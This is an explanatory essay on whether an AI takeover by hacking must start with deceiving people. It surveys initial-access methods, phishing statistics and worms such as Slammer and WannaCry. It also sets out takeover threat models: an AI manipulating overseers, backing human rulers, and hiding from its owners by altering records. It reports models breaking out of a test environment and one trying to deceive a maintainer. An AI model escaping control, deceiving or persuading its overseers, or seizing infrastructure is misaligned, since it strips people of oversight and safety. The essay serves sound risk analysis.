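# Cyberattacks that deceived no one, and whether an AI takeover by hacking must begin with persuasion

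## What counts as getting in without deceiving anyone

An attack that breaks into a computer system starts with what security professionals call initial access, which means getting code running, or a working login, inside that system. Everything later, from copying files to shutting down machinery, depends on it. Many people picture this step as a trick, typically an email that coaxes an employee into giving up a password. The strictest version of this view is the universal claim that every serious cyberattack, and so every takeover by hacking, must start by manipulating someone.

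The claim that hacking must begin with persuasion bears on the risk that a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its makers did not intend, could gain power by hacking. If the claim were true, an AI that could not deceive anyone could not break into any system, and protecting people from manipulation would be enough to stop an AI from gaining power this way. Otherwise, the software needs defending too, however wary its users become.

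### The main routes in

MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that is the usual reference for how break-ins start. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates the current version to October 2026. The catalogue groups methods by the attacker's goal and lists eleven techniques under initial access. Most involve exploiting a flaw, deceiving a person, using a login that already works, or getting in through a supplier.

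A flaw that lets someone misuse software is a vulnerability, and the input or program that takes advantage of it is an exploit. A mail server, for example, acts on data it receives from outside. If its programmers overlooked an odd form that the data can take, an attacker can send data in that form to make the server do something they never intended, even run the attacker's own instructions. Mail servers, websites and remote-access gateways are the natural targets because they are internet-facing services, programs that accept connections from anyone on the internet. MITRE's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018) counts temporary glitches and misconfigurations, such as a badly chosen setting, as weaknesses alongside programming errors. The entry does not require anyone at the target to open, click or approve anything.

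A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix. An n-day is one they use after the fix is public but before everyone has installed it. Exploits also differ in how much the victim must do. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and some worms spread without any action by a user. A zero-click exploit takes over a device, often a phone, without its owner opening, tapping or approving anything.

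Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring someone into doing something that helps an attack. Phishing, the most common form, uses a fraudulent message. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the American telecoms company's latest yearly study of break-ins, distinguishes phishing from pretexting. A phishing message sits in an inbox until the victim acts on it, whereas in pretexting the attacker takes part in a conversation, for example by phoning a help desk, and adapts an invented story along the way.

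Official definitions of social engineering differ in scope. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives several definitions, all of which involve tricking or deceiving someone. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) is broader: it covers influencing users to act, and its examples include scare tactics such as threats of consequences for not complying. Verizon's category of "social" actions also includes intimidation. The broader sense is fairer for testing the universal claim because it counts every kind of manipulation in the claim's favor, not just lies.

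An attack can require technical skill and still be social engineering. *Detection and Amelioration of Social Engineering Vulnerability in Contingency Table Data* (2023) adopts a definition in which the attacker exploits human weaknesses through social interaction, "with or without the use of technical means". For example, if an exploit in an email attachment works only after the recipient opens it, and a false story got the recipient to do so, the attack is social engineering, however brilliant the exploit.

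The third route is credential abuse, which means logging in with a real password, key or token that the attacker stole, bought, guessed or found. Cisco's threat-research arm, Talos, quotes a saying in the trade that attackers now "log on" instead of hacking anyone. Attackers get some of these credentials by phishing and others from passwords saved in browsers and other applications. MITRE also lists default accounts, whose factory-set passwords nobody changed.

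An attacker can get round a target's own defences through a supplier, either by tampering with a product before the target receives it or by using a contractor's existing access to the target's network. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1195 Supply Chain Compromise* lists places where tampering can happen, including development tools, source code, update mechanisms, and storage devices that leave the factory already infected. Verizon defines supplier involvement more broadly. It includes ordinary exploitation of a flaw in a vendor's product, on the ground that the vendor's poor quality control made the breach possible. Under that definition, one attack can belong to both the supplier route and the exploit route, so knowing that a supplier was responsible is not enough to tell whether anyone was deceived.

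The rest of MITRE's list includes infected drives, rogue hardware, nearby Wi-Fi networks and websites that attack visitors' browsers. Phishing is the only one of the eleven techniques that MITRE defines as social engineering, though several others can involve a trick. This count doesn't measure how often attackers use each technique.

### The test, and four invented cases

For judging the universal claim, an attack counts as a purely technical entry if the attacker did not have to deceive or persuade anyone into doing something the entry required.

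Only people count as deceived, so when a server accepts a forged request, it has malfunctioned and no one has been deceived. Persuasion includes threats and bribes. Deception or persuasion counts only if the attacker needed it to get in, so a phishing email sent alongside an exploit that would have worked anyway does not count. A lie told a year earlier does count if it gave the attacker the password used to get in.

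An accountant receives an email that appears to come from her company's IT department. The link opens a copy of the company's login page, she types in her password, and the attacker uses it a minute later. NIST defines phishing similarly, as luring people to a fake website to get information out of them. Although the last step was an ordinary login, this is entry by deception, because the attacker needed her to type the password and tricked her into doing it.

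Suppose a company runs a mail server with a known flaw and has not installed the fix, which has been public for three weeks. An attacker's program sends the server a malformed request and takes control. Nobody at the company reads a message or knows that the request arrived. This is purely technical entry, and the flaw is an n-day because it was already public when the attacker used it.

**A password in public code.** A programmer publishes code on a public website, forgetting that it contains the password to the company's database. An attacker finds the password with a scanner and logs in. The break-in depended on the programmer's mistake, but nobody persuaded him to make it. By the test, this is also purely technical entry, though "technical" is a slightly loose term here because the attacker exploited no software flaw.

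Such cases are hard to classify because investigators rarely know how the attacker got the credentials. They may see only a valid login from an unfamiliar place. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) notes that incident responders sometimes cannot find where stolen credentials came from, and that the source may be phishing that went unnoticed or happened outside the organisation's view. The same login record could result from a password found in public code, bought from a criminal, or typed by an employee into a fake page months before. A case in which the source is unknown is therefore not evidence for either side.

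In a poisoned update attack, an attacker breaks into a software company and hides malicious code in its next update. The company sends the update to its customers through the normal channel, and their machines install it. It is uncertain whether the attacker deceived anyone to break into the company, and whether customers who trusted the update count as deceived.

When an attacker tampers with a supplier's software update, whether anyone at the customer is deceived may depend on how the update is installed. If the machines install it automatically, no person there does anything. If an administrator has to approve it, he does so because he believes it is the supplier's honest work, and the attacker is relying on that false belief. Yet no one sends him a message or tells him a false story, and he handles the update as he does any other. Some people would call this deception by proxy, and others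 would say that the attacker abused a delivery system and never dealt with the administrator at all. Both readings are reasonable, so an argument that hacking doesn't always require deception should not rest on an update that a person approved.

The other uncertainty is how the attacker got into the supplier. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* treats breaches through poisoned updates as ultimately caused by the earlier incident at the software maker, and the test has to cover that incident too. If the attacker got in by phishing one of the supplier's developers, the operation required deception, even though none of the customers' staff saw it.

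### Carelessness and manipulation

The administrator who left the server unpatched was careless, but nobody manipulated him. Verizon's classification treats carelessness and manipulation separately. "Social" actions use deception, manipulation or intimidation, while "error" actions cover anything that someone did, or left undone, "incorrectly or inadvertently". Training staff to distrust strangers may protect the accountant from the fake login page, but it won't protect the server, where a person or an automatic process has to install the fix.

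Statistics often don't separate deception from other human involvement. Verizon also publishes a figure for the "human element", meaning breaches in which a person played some part. It includes employees who fall for phishing emails and employees who send a customer list to the wrong address by mistake. In 2024 Verizon removed malicious insiders from the category but kept honest mistakes, because it wanted the figure to reflect what security training might prevent. The category is still much broader than deception, so a large figure for it doesn't show that most attacks begin with a trick.

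People who give unwitting help fall between the careless and the deceived. They do, or fail to do, something that aids an attack, though nobody has lied to them. Examples are an engineer who carries an infected drive from one machine to another and an employee who reads her usual news site on a day when attackers have planted an exploit in it. If the attacker instead leaves the drive in a car park labelled "Salaries", or emails the employee a false reason to visit the site, entry now depends on deception. MITRE's entry for removable media covers both drives that run their contents as soon as someone plugs them in and files renamed to trick someone into opening them. Classifying an attack therefore requires the details of the case as well as the name of the technique.

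A defender of the universal claim could answer that human failure is behind every break-in, because somebody wrote the flawed code and somebody put the server on the internet. That is true, but no attack could refute this version of the claim. It also no longer supports the conclusion that made the original claim interesting, that protecting people from manipulation would stop every attack, because people would still make mistakes that nobody induced.

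### Three claims that people run together

"Hackers always start with people" can mean at least three things, and the evidence that would refute one of them may leave another untouched.

A single clean case refutes the claim that deception always comes first. In a clean case, investigators have established how the attackers got in, the method worked without inducing anyone to do anything, and no earlier lie supplied a password or anything else the attack needed. The attack must also be serious by a standard set in advance, so that someone defending the claim cannot dismiss each counterexample as minor. Cases with an unexplained login do not qualify, nor do cases in which a person approved the update.

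A more modest claim is that deception usually comes first. *Social Engineering Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World vs. Cyberspace* (2022) makes a still weaker claim, that social engineering is "often the first step of sophisticated attacks". A few counterexamples can't refute either claim, because both are about frequency. A sound count showing that most attacks needed no deception would refute "usually".

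It is hard to count the break-ins that began without deception. Verizon's figures record the first action that investigators can determine, which may not be the first that happened. Verizon also began to track pretexting as a way in for the 2026 edition of its report, and this change caused part of that year's fall in recorded credential abuse, since the two often occur in the same breach. The result may also depend on which break-ins are counted, because deception could be the first step in most break-ins at ordinary firms but in few of the most serious ones, or the reverse.

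The last claim is that an attacker must deceive someone at some point before holding real power. An attacker who gets in through a software flaw might still have to fool someone later, perhaps to get a payment approved, to stop the staff from disconnecting the machines, or to have orders obeyed. A case of purely technical entry therefore doesn't refute the claim, and neither would evidence that every break-in began with an exploit. Refuting it would take a complete path from first entry to real power with nobody deceived along the way. No cyberattack has yet ended in a takeover, so the evidence has to come from attacks that went part of the way, together with arguments about whether the remaining steps need people's cooperation and whether an attacker could get that cooperation honestly.

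## Three views on whether a takeover by hacking must begin with deception

Security companies and writers on AI risk give three main answers. Some think attackers start with people, because fooling a person is easier than breaking into a well-maintained computer. Others think an attacker who knows the right software flaws never has to talk to anyone. Still others accept that an attacker may get in by technical means, but think nobody can hold power for long without people's help, so persuasion comes later.

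Few people defend the strict claim that hacking must always begin with deception. The closest claim comes from Proofpoint, which sells email security. Computer Weekly's *Social engineering a factor in virtually all cyber attacks, report claims* summarises Proofpoint's research as showing that "almost every single cyber attack" involves tricking someone at some stage. This leaves room for attacks that deceive no one and for attacks in which the deception comes after the break-in.

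### People come first

KnowBe4, an American company that sells security-awareness training and simulated phishing tests, has argued for years that attackers get in mainly through people. In *If Social Engineering Is 70%*, its employee Roger Grimes (2024) finds that 70 to 90 percent of successful hacking involves social engineering. He thinks anyone who reports a lower share is classifying attacks wrongly or leaving out a large group of victims, such as people at home. While working at Microsoft, Grimes saw customers buy expensive defences and get hacked anyway, mostly through social engineering and less often through unpatched software. KnowBe4 profits from the claim, and his article ends by offering a product demonstration, but Grimes says he already believed the claim before he joined the company and changed jobs because of it.

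Grimes (2023), in *Social Engineering Is the Number One Cybersecurity Problem by Far*, looked for the original cause of thousands of breaches in a database kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American non-profit. When the records didn't include a cause, he tried to email or telephone people involved. Among the breaches whose cause he could establish, at least 70 percent involved social engineering and 20 to 40 percent involved unpatched software. The shares can overlap because one attack may use both a fraudulent email and an unpatched flaw.

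Even if these figures are accurate, they contradict the universal claim. If social engineering plays a part in 70 to 90 percent of break-ins, 10 to 30 percent happen without it.

The true share may also be lower. Grimes thinks stolen credentials probably come from social engineering, so companies that list credential theft as a separate cause undercount social engineering. But investigators often don't know how credentials were stolen, and he is assuming the answer in those cases. He also expects that a survey covering people at home would put the share in the high nineties, because nearly everyone receives attempted scams each year. But most attempts fail, and many scams that succeed, such as the romance frauds he mentions, take the victim's money without breaking into any computer.

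There is better support for the more modest claim that social engineering is the most common cause of attacks, even if it may cause less than half of them. Grimes lists reports from other companies that attribute anywhere from 40 to over 90 percent of attacks to social engineering, and says nearly all of them rank it first. In IBM's report for 2023, phishing accounted for 41 percent of incidents and attacks on internet-facing applications for 26 percent. His colleague Javvad Malik compared a hundred reports from 43 companies and found that social engineering came first in the vast majority. Unit 42, the threat-research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes social engineering as dominant, though only a little more than a third of the cases its responders handled in a year began that way.

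### Where the 91 and 98 percent figures came from

Two higher figures often appear in training material and news stories. The first is that 91 percent of cyberattacks begin with spear phishing, which is phishing aimed at a particular person or group. It comes from *Spear-Phishing Email* (2012), a short paper in which the security company Trend Micro analysed emails it had collected between February and September of that year. The paper gives 91 percent as the share of "targeted attacks" that involve spear phishing. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks an organisation, gets into its network and tries to steal confidential information, so a worm that infects any machine it can reach doesn't count. The paper also doesn't explain how Trend Micro would have found targeted attacks that used no email, and a study that starts from a collection of phishing emails could easily miss them.

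The result was soon repeated without its restriction to targeted attacks. Trend Micro's press release of 28 November 2012, *Over 90 Percent of Targeted Attacks Derived from Spear Phishing Emails*, referred only to targeted attacks. A day later, in *91% of cyberattacks begin with spear phishing email* (2012), KnowBe4's founder, Stu Sjouwerman, quoted a news story that had changed "targeted attacks" to "cyberattacks" and "involve" to "begin with". He was still using the broader wording eight years later.

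The 98 percent figure is harder to trace. Sjouwerman (2021), in *Social Engineering is a Core Element of Nearly Every Cyber Attack*, took it from the security firm PurpleSec. PurpleSec writes on its site that nearly 98 percent of all cyberattacks rely on some form of social engineering, but gives no source beside the sentence. It then says that attackers distribute malware by email about 92 percent of the time.

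Both numbers resemble figures in Verizon's *2018 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Verizon found that email carried 92.4 percent of the malware in one of its datasets, and that phishing and pretexting made up 98 percent of social incidents. The second figure means only that attackers who used social engineering nearly always used phishing or pretexting, its two main forms. Social attacks featured in 17 percent of that year's breaches.

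At least one firm, the security company Tripwire (2018), misread the 98 percent when the report came out. It told its readers that 98 percent of incidents involved phishing and pretexting, omitting the word "social" before "incidents". Others reported the figure correctly, including Sjouwerman (2018) in *Ransomware, Phishing, and Pretexting in the Annual Verizon Databreach Report*, but three years later he applied it to all attacks. PurpleSec's number probably began as the same misreading, though this has not been proven.

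The 17 percent figure has its own weakness, because it excludes more than 43,000 breaches in which malware on customers' own devices had captured their passwords. Verizon set these aside because so many similar cases would have obscured the others. Some of those customers were probably tricked into installing the malware, so including these breaches might change the figure considerably.

The highest figure comes from Proofpoint (2019), which reported that more than 99 percent of the threats it observed needed someone to open a file, follow a link or take some similar step. The data came from its own customers over 18 months. Proofpoint watches email and cloud accounts, so it probably misses most exploits aimed at a customer's remote-access gateway. It also counted threats, most of which presumably never led to a break-in.

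### Why an attacker might still prefer to lie

The case for starting with people doesn't depend on these percentages. Kevin Epstein, a vice president at Proofpoint, gave one argument for it in 2019 when he said that sending fraudulent emails and stealing credentials was easier and far more profitable than building an exploit, which takes time and money and will probably fail. On this view, an attacker who can get a password by asking for it has no reason to spend months looking for a flaw.

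Deception also tends to keep working longer than a software exploit. An exploit stops working on a machine once the software maker's fix is installed, but no update can reach everyone who might believe a story about an unpaid invoice. Training helps, but an attacker who can write to many people needs only one of them to give in. In the simulated phishing campaigns that Verizon described in 2018, an average of 4 percent of recipients clicked. If each recipient decides independently, the chance of at least one click from *n* people is 1 − 0.96ⁿ, or about 64 percent for 25 people and 87 percent for 50. A click isn't yet a break-in, but these odds show why an organisation can't rely on its average employee to keep attackers out.

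The argument most relevant to a takeover is that every important system has someone with authority over it. However good the software, an administrator can change its settings, and a manager can order the administrator to do so. An attacker who persuades either of them gets past the technical defences without defeating them. Skilled attackers do use this route. In its 2018 report, Verizon found phishing in 70 percent of the breaches it linked to governments.

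Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, made a similar argument about AI. People often suggested to him that a dangerous AI would be harmless on an isolated computer. In a dialogue on his website, one speaker replies that no amount of security on the computer matters, because "Humans are not secure." The speaker adds that a mind that thinks faster and better than a human could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal.

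Yudkowsky turned the argument into a role-playing game called the AI-box experiment. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper*, a later player's account, summarises the rules. One person plays the AI and the other a gatekeeper, and they exchange text messages for two hours. The AI wins if the gatekeeper types an agreed phrase that releases it. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and the release doesn't count if the gatekeeper was tricked into it. The later player lost as gatekeeper. Such games suggest that some people will knowingly do what they had resolved not to, though a person who agrees to play a game has much less at stake than a real guard.

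The box argument doesn't establish that persuasion must come first, because it begins with an AI whose only connection to the world is a conversation with a person. An AI connected to a network may have other ways out. Yudkowsky's essay *Shut up and do the impossible* also allows for other ways, since he expects a superintelligence to talk its way out unless it does "something even more creative than that". Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, describes how two OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and attacked another AI company.

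In *Persuasion Tools*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) considers software that changes people's minds. He expects the software to improve gradually and defences against it to improve too, so public reasoning deteriorates, but not massively. That could make a society worse at responding to any threat from AI, but it has little to do with how an attacker gets into a computer.

Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026), in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, are more worried. They argue that an AI could persuade people to make decisions that weaken the development, containment, oversight or governance of AI systems, including itself. In their opinion, AI-safety researchers have concentrated on technical sabotage and treated human overseers as reliable, even though security specialists routinely call people the weakest link. Their concern grew after a model tried to deceive the maintainer of a software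 project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

They also surveyed eight researchers who had worked on loss of control over AI or related subjects. Each read five imagined cases, judged how realistic they were and ranked them by risk. The group found most of the cases realistic but disagreed widely on the rankings. Nearly every case received every rank from at least one person. On average, the experts thought a scheming AI, one that secretly pursues its own goals, would make a harmful decision about 20 to 30 percentage points more likely than a non-scheming AI would. For one case, individual estimates ranged from under 5 points to over 30.

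The estimates differed partly because people made different assumptions about monitoring. Those who gave low estimates tended to think it would stop the attempt, while those who gave high ones tended to assume the AI had already got past it. Levy and colleagues treat the numbers as a rough guide because the group was so small. The survey supports the general claim that persuasion is a serious risk, but it provides no evidence that persuasion must come first, and Levy and colleagues don't claim that it must.

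### Software flaws are enough

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes several abilities that could help a superintelligent AI gain power, such as strategic planning and inventing new technology. He lists hacking and manipulating people as separate abilities, so on his account an AI could be very good at one and poor at the other. The list alone doesn't show that hacking would be enough for a takeover. People who believe it would be enough rely mainly on differences between attacking software and attacking people.

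Exploits are easier to reuse than lies. Every copy of a program contains the same flaws, so an exploit that works on one machine will usually work on every other machine with the same version and similar settings. The attacker has to discover the flaw only once and can then reuse the exploit with little extra effort. A lie has to work on each person separately, and people differ in what they believe, how busy they are and whom they ask for advice. AI narrows this gap, because a program can now write a separate, plausible message for each of a million recipients, but the recipients will still differ. Defenders benefit from copying too, since a single fix protects every machine that installs it. The attacker's advantage is therefore greatest with a zero-day, or in the weeks when a fix exists but many organisations haven't applied it.

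Exploiting software is also faster than deceiving people. A server processes a malformed request in a fraction of a second at any hour, whereas a phishing email has no effect until someone reads it. In Verizon's 2018 data on simulated phishing, the first click in a typical campaign came after 16 minutes, and most people who clicked did so within a little over an hour. An hour's delay would matter little to a spy who plans to stay for a year, but it could decide the outcome for an AI that had to seize thousands of systems before anyone could react.

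The third advantage of an exploit over deception is that, if it works, nobody has a strange conversation to remember. Everyone an attacker tries to deceive may raise the alarm, including the people who don't fall for it. An attacker who writes to 50 people to be fairly sure of one click also gives about 48 others something to report. In the same simulations, the first report usually arrived after about 28 minutes. Levy and colleagues point out that a failed attempt at persuasion can also leave an overseer more attentive and less trusting.

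The evidence for this last argument is mixed. Employees reported only 17 percent of the phishing campaigns in Verizon's data, so most of the attackers would have drawn no response from the security team. Exploits can also be noticed, because they can crash the program they target and often leave traces in logs that monitoring software checks. Which method is more likely to be detected depends on how alert an organisation's employees are and how good its monitoring software is.

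*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about how an AI might gain power through people, reports a broader version of the argument, made by a friend who disagreed with the author. The friend thought that people notice odd events, adapt to new tricks and push back against attempts to gain power over them, while a computer can be "fine one minute then hacked the next". The author replied that historical figures had taken over countries despite such resistance, so a superintelligent AI could too.

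In the discussion under the essay, one commenter gives a reason to expect AI to master hacking before persuasion. People have always competed at persuading one another, but not at programming, so they may already be close to the limit of what persuasion can do. Programming is also easier for an AI to practise, because it can check at once whether its code works, whereas changing someone's mind may take weeks and the result is harder to measure. The commenter wasn't sure, because AI systems already argue rather well. Levy and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts who had an incentive to persuade. So the claim that people are near the limit of persuasion looks weak, though the point about practice still stands.

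The main objection to the view is cost. If a working exploit against a careful organisation is rare and expensive, an attacker may run out of exploits before running out of targets. Epstein was describing human criminals in 2019, and an AI that finds flaws cheaply would change his comparison. AI also makes lying cheaper, so the comparison depends on which cost falls further. Yet a takeover would require only that hacking worked well enough at the places that mattered, even if it wasn't the cheaper method everywhere.

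### A technical way in, then power through people

An attacker who breaks into a computer controls it until its owners notice and take it back. An AI that wanted lasting power would also need electricity, replacement hardware and somewhere safe to run, all of which people now supply. Many of these people could shut a machine down if they understood what it was doing. On this view, a takeover might begin with an exploit but would stall unless people went along with it.

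*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* describes how an AI could get that help. It would assist a number of ambitious people and concentrate on those who made progress until one controlled a country. The dictators of the twentieth century could order their subjects to build whatever the military needed, and an AI behind such a ruler could have its own infrastructure built the same way. The essay answers the objection that Lenin and Bonaparte owed their success to luck by noting that an AI could back many candidates at once and wait years for a crisis. It adds that the head of an AI company would be an obvious early target for persuasion, because the company's products reach so many users and so much software.

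The essay argues that working through people would be enough for an AI to take over, but its author doesn't think an AI would have to do it this way and expects there are "far quicker paths". A commenter raises the question of whether it would be necessary, asking what an AI would do with its power if it could persuade anyone of anything but couldn't run a civilisation without human workers. Another commenter answers that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the production of robots able to do the work, and then take over.

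If that answer is right, the dependence on people lasts only until machines can do the work. Something similar applies to coups. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson, a researcher, discusses how people stage coups without AI, why AI might make coups easier, and what a leader could do with AI systems loyal to one person. A plotter has ordinarily needed soldiers and officials to follow orders, and any of them could refuse. Replacing them with loyal machines would remove that check for a human plotter, and perhaps for an AI as well.

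An AI that needed people's help wouldn't necessarily have to deceive them. It could pay them, threaten them, or sincerely offer them better treatment once it was in charge. Threats and bribes still count as social engineering in the broad sense of manipulation, but ordinary wages don't. However, few people would knowingly work for an AI that had escaped its owners' control, so it would have a strong motive to hide what it was. It might have to hide from its owners anyway. An intruder that alters a company's records so that everything looks normal has deceived the staff who read them, even if it never sends them a message.

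People who hold this view can accept every argument that an AI could break in by purely technical means. Their only disagreement with those who think software flaws are enough is about what happens afterwards. If this view is right, defenders who fail to keep an AI out of their systems could still stop it later by making sure that no single person who believes a convincing story can hand over money, machines or authority.

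### "A human is always involved somewhere"

Someone can defend the universal claim by tracing any break-in back to a human failure, such as a missed update or a flawed line of code. The trace can always reach a person, because even if an AI wrote the code, people built the AI.

The Australian security specialist Troy Hunt makes a partly similar argument in *Fixing Data Breaches Part 1*. He writes that every data breach he sees results from a human mistake, and often from several. His examples include missed updates and databases that their owners left open to the internet. In one case, a coding mistake let strangers look up trips that owners of Nissan's electric car had made and control the car's heating.

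Hunt is probably right about this, and he sensibly concludes that teaching programmers to avoid common errors costs little compared with what a single error can cost. He cites the British telecoms company TalkTalk, which put the cost of one breach at £42 million after a 16-year-old exploited a well-known type of flaw. Hunt sells courses for programmers and acknowledges that interest. But he doesn't suggest that anyone tricked the programmers, and nobody had to lie to Nissan's staff to read those trip records. The universal claim requires that the attacker manipulated someone, and the fact that mistakes are everywhere doesn't show this.

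Public statements sometimes treat human error as if it meant being deceived, without saying so. According to Connector's *Nearly 98% Of Cyber Attacks Exploit Human Errors, Experts Warn*, the Cyber Security Council of the United Arab Emirates attributes nearly 98 percent of attacks to human error "rather than technical vulnerabilities". The explanation that follows is about criminals who exploit people's trust. An unpatched server is both a human error and a technical vulnerability, so the contrast makes sense only if "error" means falling for a trick.

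The same reasoning works in reverse. This Week in Security's *That company's big hack probably wasn't an employee's fault* argues that companies blame employees for failures of design and investment. If one wrong click can bring down a company, the company built its systems badly. Someone could extend this argument to trace every successful phishing attack to a technical failure and conclude that all hacking is technical. Either chain of reasoning can always be completed, so neither shows whether an attacker had to deceive anyone.

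Even if a human mistake lies behind every break-in, an AI that couldn't persuade anyone could still exploit the mistakes people had already made.

### Where the views part

With the regress set aside, the disagreement comes down to five questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. Did the famous attacks that look purely technical really involve no deception? If even one of them involved none, the universal claim is false.

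2. How often do attackers get in without deceiving anyone? If they rarely do, KnowBe4's advice on where to spend money could be sound even though the universal claim is false. If they often do, an organisation that trained its staff perfectly would still have a large problem.

3. Can AI systems do it? Human experts wrote the best-known worms and phone exploits. The view that software flaws are enough applies to AI only if AI systems can find and use such flaws themselves, and it gains strength if they hack better than they lie.

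4. Does it work on well-defended targets? A takeover would have to reach places such as military networks and AI companies, where skilled staff install fixes quickly and some machines have no internet connection. Those who think people come first expect the staff to be the weak point there, because the software is so much harder to attack.

5. Can entry without deception lead to power without deception? The answer depends on how long an AI would need human labour, money and permission, and on whether it could get them without lying.

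## Worms that spread by themselves, from Morris to WannaCry and NotPetya

Self-spreading worms look like the clearest counterexamples to the universal claim, because they can move between machines too fast for an attacker to persuade anyone. Such a worm repeatedly picks an address on the network, checks whether a machine there runs a vulnerable program, uses the flaw to run its own code on that machine, and copies itself across. Each new copy does the same, so every infection adds another machine to the search. By contrast, ILOVEYOU, which spread around the world in May 2000, needed someone to open an email attachment that posed as a love letter for each new infection.

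Some worms combine the two approaches, so each worm needs to be checked separately. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) lists at least five ways the Nimda worm of September 2001 probably spread. It attacked web servers directly and also mailed itself out as an attachment.

The universal claim concerns only serious attacks. A reasonable standard is that the attack interrupted services on which people's health, safety or money depend.

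### Morris and Slammer

In November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the first worm to spread widely on the internet. Nobody had to read or approve anything for it to spread, because it exploited weaknesses in two common network programs, guessed passwords, and moved between machines whose owners had set them to trust one another. Morris apparently meant no harm, but his program infected the same machines repeatedly until they could do nothing else. The usual estimate of about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time, was little more than a guess. Morris gained nothing from the worm and was convicted of a crime for releasing it.

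Researchers measured the spread of Slammer, also called Sapphire, much more precisely. It began shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Microsoft had released a fix six months earlier, so the flaw was an n-day. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, give or take a second. The worm infected at least 75,000 machines, and it reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

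The researchers got these figures by monitoring blocks of internet addresses, including one that nobody was using. Slammer picked its targets at random, so they could estimate its total traffic from the amount that reached a block of known size. They saw 74,856 different infected addresses in the first half hour. The true number was higher, because a mistake in the worm's random-number generator kept some copies from ever trying the monitored addresses.

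Staniford and colleagues had already published an equation for this kind of growth, which they fitted to the Code Red worm of 2001:

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a)

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, *t* is time, and *K* is the number of machines that one infected machine can find and infect per unit of time at the start. The factor (1 − *a*) slows growth as more of the worm's attempts hit machines that it has already infected. The solution is an S-shaped curve, which biologists also use for epidemics:

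a = 1 / (1 + e^(−K(t − T)))

*T* is the time at which half the vulnerable machines are infected. Early on, *a* is close to zero and growth is almost exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 / *K*. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, so its *K* was about 4.9 per minute. Moore and colleagues give 7 per minute, which seems to be the number of doublings per minute (60 / 8.5 ≈ 7.1) rather than *K*.

If the number of infected machines kept doubling every 8.5 seconds, it would grow from one to 75,000 in log₂ 75,000 ≈ 16.2 doublings, or about 138 seconds. But if only 75,000 machines are vulnerable, growth slows as fewer remain to infect. By the logistic equation, only half would be infected after 138 seconds, and 90 percent after about 165 seconds.

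The real worm followed the curve closely at first and then fell behind it, because it ran out of network capacity. The entire worm fit in one 404-byte packet, and an infected machine could send these packets without waiting for replies, so its speed was limited mainly by its internet connection. Early on, an infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses per second on average, and the fastest that the researchers saw tried 26,000. After about three minutes, many copies were competing for the same connections, and some networks had shut down under the load. Each new infection then added less to the search than earlier ones had. Slammer's own traffic was lowering *K*, which the equation treats as constant.

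Code Red spread far more slowly than Slammer, with infections doubling about every 37 minutes, because it had to wait for each target to respond. It still infected more machines, over 359,000, so speed alone doesn't determine how far a worm spreads.

Slammer infected most vulnerable machines in less time than a typical phishing campaign takes to get its first click. Network administrators at many sites were blocking its traffic within an hour, which eased the congestion but didn't limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could.

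Slammer contained no code for stealing or destroying data. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) attributes most of the disruption to the traffic the worm produced. Airlines cancelled flights, and part of Bank of America's cash machine network failed, as did data-entry terminals at the emergency call service in Bellevue, Washington. As far as anyone knows, whoever wrote the worm gained nothing from it. Moore and colleagues point out that a more sophisticated worm could have gone quiet after ten minutes and stayed on the 75,000 infected machines for later use. Defenders might never have identified many of those machines.

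### WannaCry

WannaCry used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Microsoft (2017) released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later, on 14 April according to Palo Alto Networks, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, an exploit for the flaw that apparently came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). emptywheel's *In media res*, an article about the FBI's investigation of WannaCry, says that the Shadow Brokers had offered to auction a set of files in January, and that the NSA knew the exploit was among them. The agency therefore had time to warn Microsoft before the fix came out.

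WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. An FBI agent's affidavit, published by the US Department of Justice, attributes it to North Korean hackers and describes two earlier versions from February to April 2017. Those versions used stolen logins to spread, only inside networks the attackers had already entered, and they hit few victims. The May version was nearly identical but used the exploit to spread by itself. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as real attacks provide, and it suggests that the exploit was the reason WannaCry spread worldwide.

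The attackers didn't have to discover the flaw, and they may not have had to write much of the exploit. The affidavit describes research suggesting they copied code from RiskSense, a security company that had published its own version of the exploit so that testers could check their clients' systems.

WannaCry began to spread on the morning of 12 May. Each infected computer tried to infect the other machines on its local network and random addresses across the internet. The worm reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

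Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped WannaCry largely by accident. In MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he describes finding reports of infected hospitals all over the country. He ran a copy of the worm on a test machine and saw that it tried to contact an unregistered web domain. He registered the domain to track the infections, as he had done with thousands of other domains. But WannaCry was written to shut down if the domain answered, so new infections no longer encrypted files or spread. Hutchins learned this only hours later, after a colleague had wrongly told him that registering the domain had set off the encryption.

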